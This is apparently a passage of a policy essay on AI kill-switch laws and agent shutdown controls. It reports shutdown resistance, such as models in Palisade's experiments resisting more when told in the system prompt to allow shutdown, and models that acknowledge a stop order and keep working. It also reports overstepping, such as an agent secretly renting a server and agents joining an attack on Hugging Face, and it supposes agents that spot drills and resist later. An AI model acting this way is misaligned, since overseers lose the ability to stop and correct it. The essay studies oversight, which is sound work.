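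Perez would let the responsible agency send emergency orders to the companies whose infrastructure agents depend on, such as cloud providers and hosts of AI models. The agency could issue these orders when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act it would have to wait for an incident. Each order would include the reasons for it and the conditions for restarting, and would expire after a short time unless the agency showed that it was still needed. Such an order could help the wholesaler stop a server her agent had secretly rented, if somebody knew which company hosted it.

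### Controls the agent cannot alter

A law that only required developers to tell their models to accept shutdown would achieve little. In Palisade's experiments, most models became more likely to resist when researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's messages. Perez concludes that the model treats any instruction as one more consideration. He argues that shutdown must depend on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around, such as cancelling a credential or cutting a connection from outside.

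Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the objection that a clever model might disable the switch, hide its motives or copy itself across the internet. External controls mainly help stop a model from disabling the switch.

The person ordering a shutdown also has to prove who they are. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match an agent owner's. On his instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Perez would have a separate system verify the order and carry it out. This would prevent the agent from confirming that a request was genuine and then continuing to work, as some models did in the *ShutdownMod* tests.

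Perez also studied 1,213 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm. He used two language models to classify the reports and settled many of their disagreements himself. In about 80 percent of the incidents, nothing stopped the system. He judged that a stop had been possible but absent in 632 incidents. In 506 of these, nobody had the legal authority to require one, and in 126 the technology was missing.

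The pattern was reversed for agents. The technology was missing in 30 of the 35 such cases that involved them. This suggests that giving officials more authority would not be enough, but 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about an agent that works through email and websites. The larger figures are uncertain too, partly because Perez counted deepfakes and similar content as lacking legal authority, although many of these cases could also count as technical failures.

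### Drills before access

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill" before an agent receives any access to an organisation's systems. Testers order the agent to stop, then check that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach those systems. The proposal is especially for buyers in defence and critical infrastructure, who would also have to test agents working as a team because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

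A drill can provide better evidence than a test of the agent's goals. An agent that recognises the drill may stop then and resist later. But testers can check for themselves whether a cancelled password still works, so that part of the result doesn't depend on the agent's intentions.

A drill held before the agent gets network access can't cover accounts and servers it sets up later. The wholesaler's agent might have passed in the first week, before it rented a server for the packaging job. A law requiring drills would therefore need to have them repeated, including after the agent had been working for months.

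### Who has to repair the effects

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote a report on agents to accompany the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They define "interruptibility" as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls the agent can't tamper with. They say developers should build controls that range from slowing the agent to shutting it down completely, and organisations that use the agent should decide in advance how serious a problem must be before they intervene.

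Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for reversing its effects there when necessary. This may be the organisation using the agent, the company providing the platform, or both. Under this principle, the wholesaler and her hosting company could remove programs from a rented server. It is less clear who should deal with effects elsewhere. For example, the principle doesn't require OpenAI to pay DseWiki's operator for the time he spends deleting its agents' pages.

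The principle is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. The recommendations don't cover an agent that works as built but pursues misaligned goals, or how to safely retire an agent that is no longer needed.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes close to a duty of repair by requiring that overseers be able to "override or reverse" a high-risk system's output. Reversing an output may mean withdrawing a wrong loan decision, but it doesn't recall an email or compensate its recipient.

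Perez suggests delaying the effects of some actions so that there is less to repair. A law could require a bank to hold certain transfers before settling them, or software to keep deleted files recoverable for a time. If the wholesaler's agent had to wait an hour before sending an attachment to a new recipient, the wholesaler could stop it from sending the customer list to the wrong supplier. Delays can also do harm, so Perez would limit them to actions dangerous enough to justify the wait.

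### Objections to kill-switch laws

Shutting down a widely used model could disrupt hospitals, banks and many smaller businesses. Both American bills address this risk. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown would pose to critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act directs DHS to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version, though an earlier version may have the same fault as the current one. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running during an AI shutdown.

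An official could misuse a powerful shutdown switch by ordering a shutdown on weak evidence, or an attacker could impersonate the official. Authentication helps prevent impersonation, and the AI Kill Switch Act provides a way to appeal an official's order. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to decide. If DHS did not answer in that time, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The order would stay in force while DHS reconsidered it, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before DHS had to answer. Suspending the order during that time, however, could let a dangerous system keep running for the week.

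There is also no single switch for all the models and companies involved. Jason Rebholz, who heads a company that helps businesses monitor their agents, tells IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible" today and compares it to shutting down the internet globally. He recommends that businesses control their own agents and keep other people's out. The AI Kill Switch Act would require each company to be able to stop its own systems, so it doesn't depend on a universal switch. But one agent may depend on several companies. If stopping it completely requires six companies to act, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of acting within an hour, the chance that all six do so is about 53 percent (0.9^6).

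Perez would therefore require these companies to agree on a binding plan before anyone deploys the agent. He cites the Conficker computer worm of 2008, which a voluntary coalition of companies and internet organisations worked to contain. A participant later said that the coalition couldn't force members to do anything, because they would have left.

Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their licence. Nobody would have to find every copy of an AI to stop it, as long as the copies ran on such chips. Refusing to renew a chip's licence would also stop everything else running on it.
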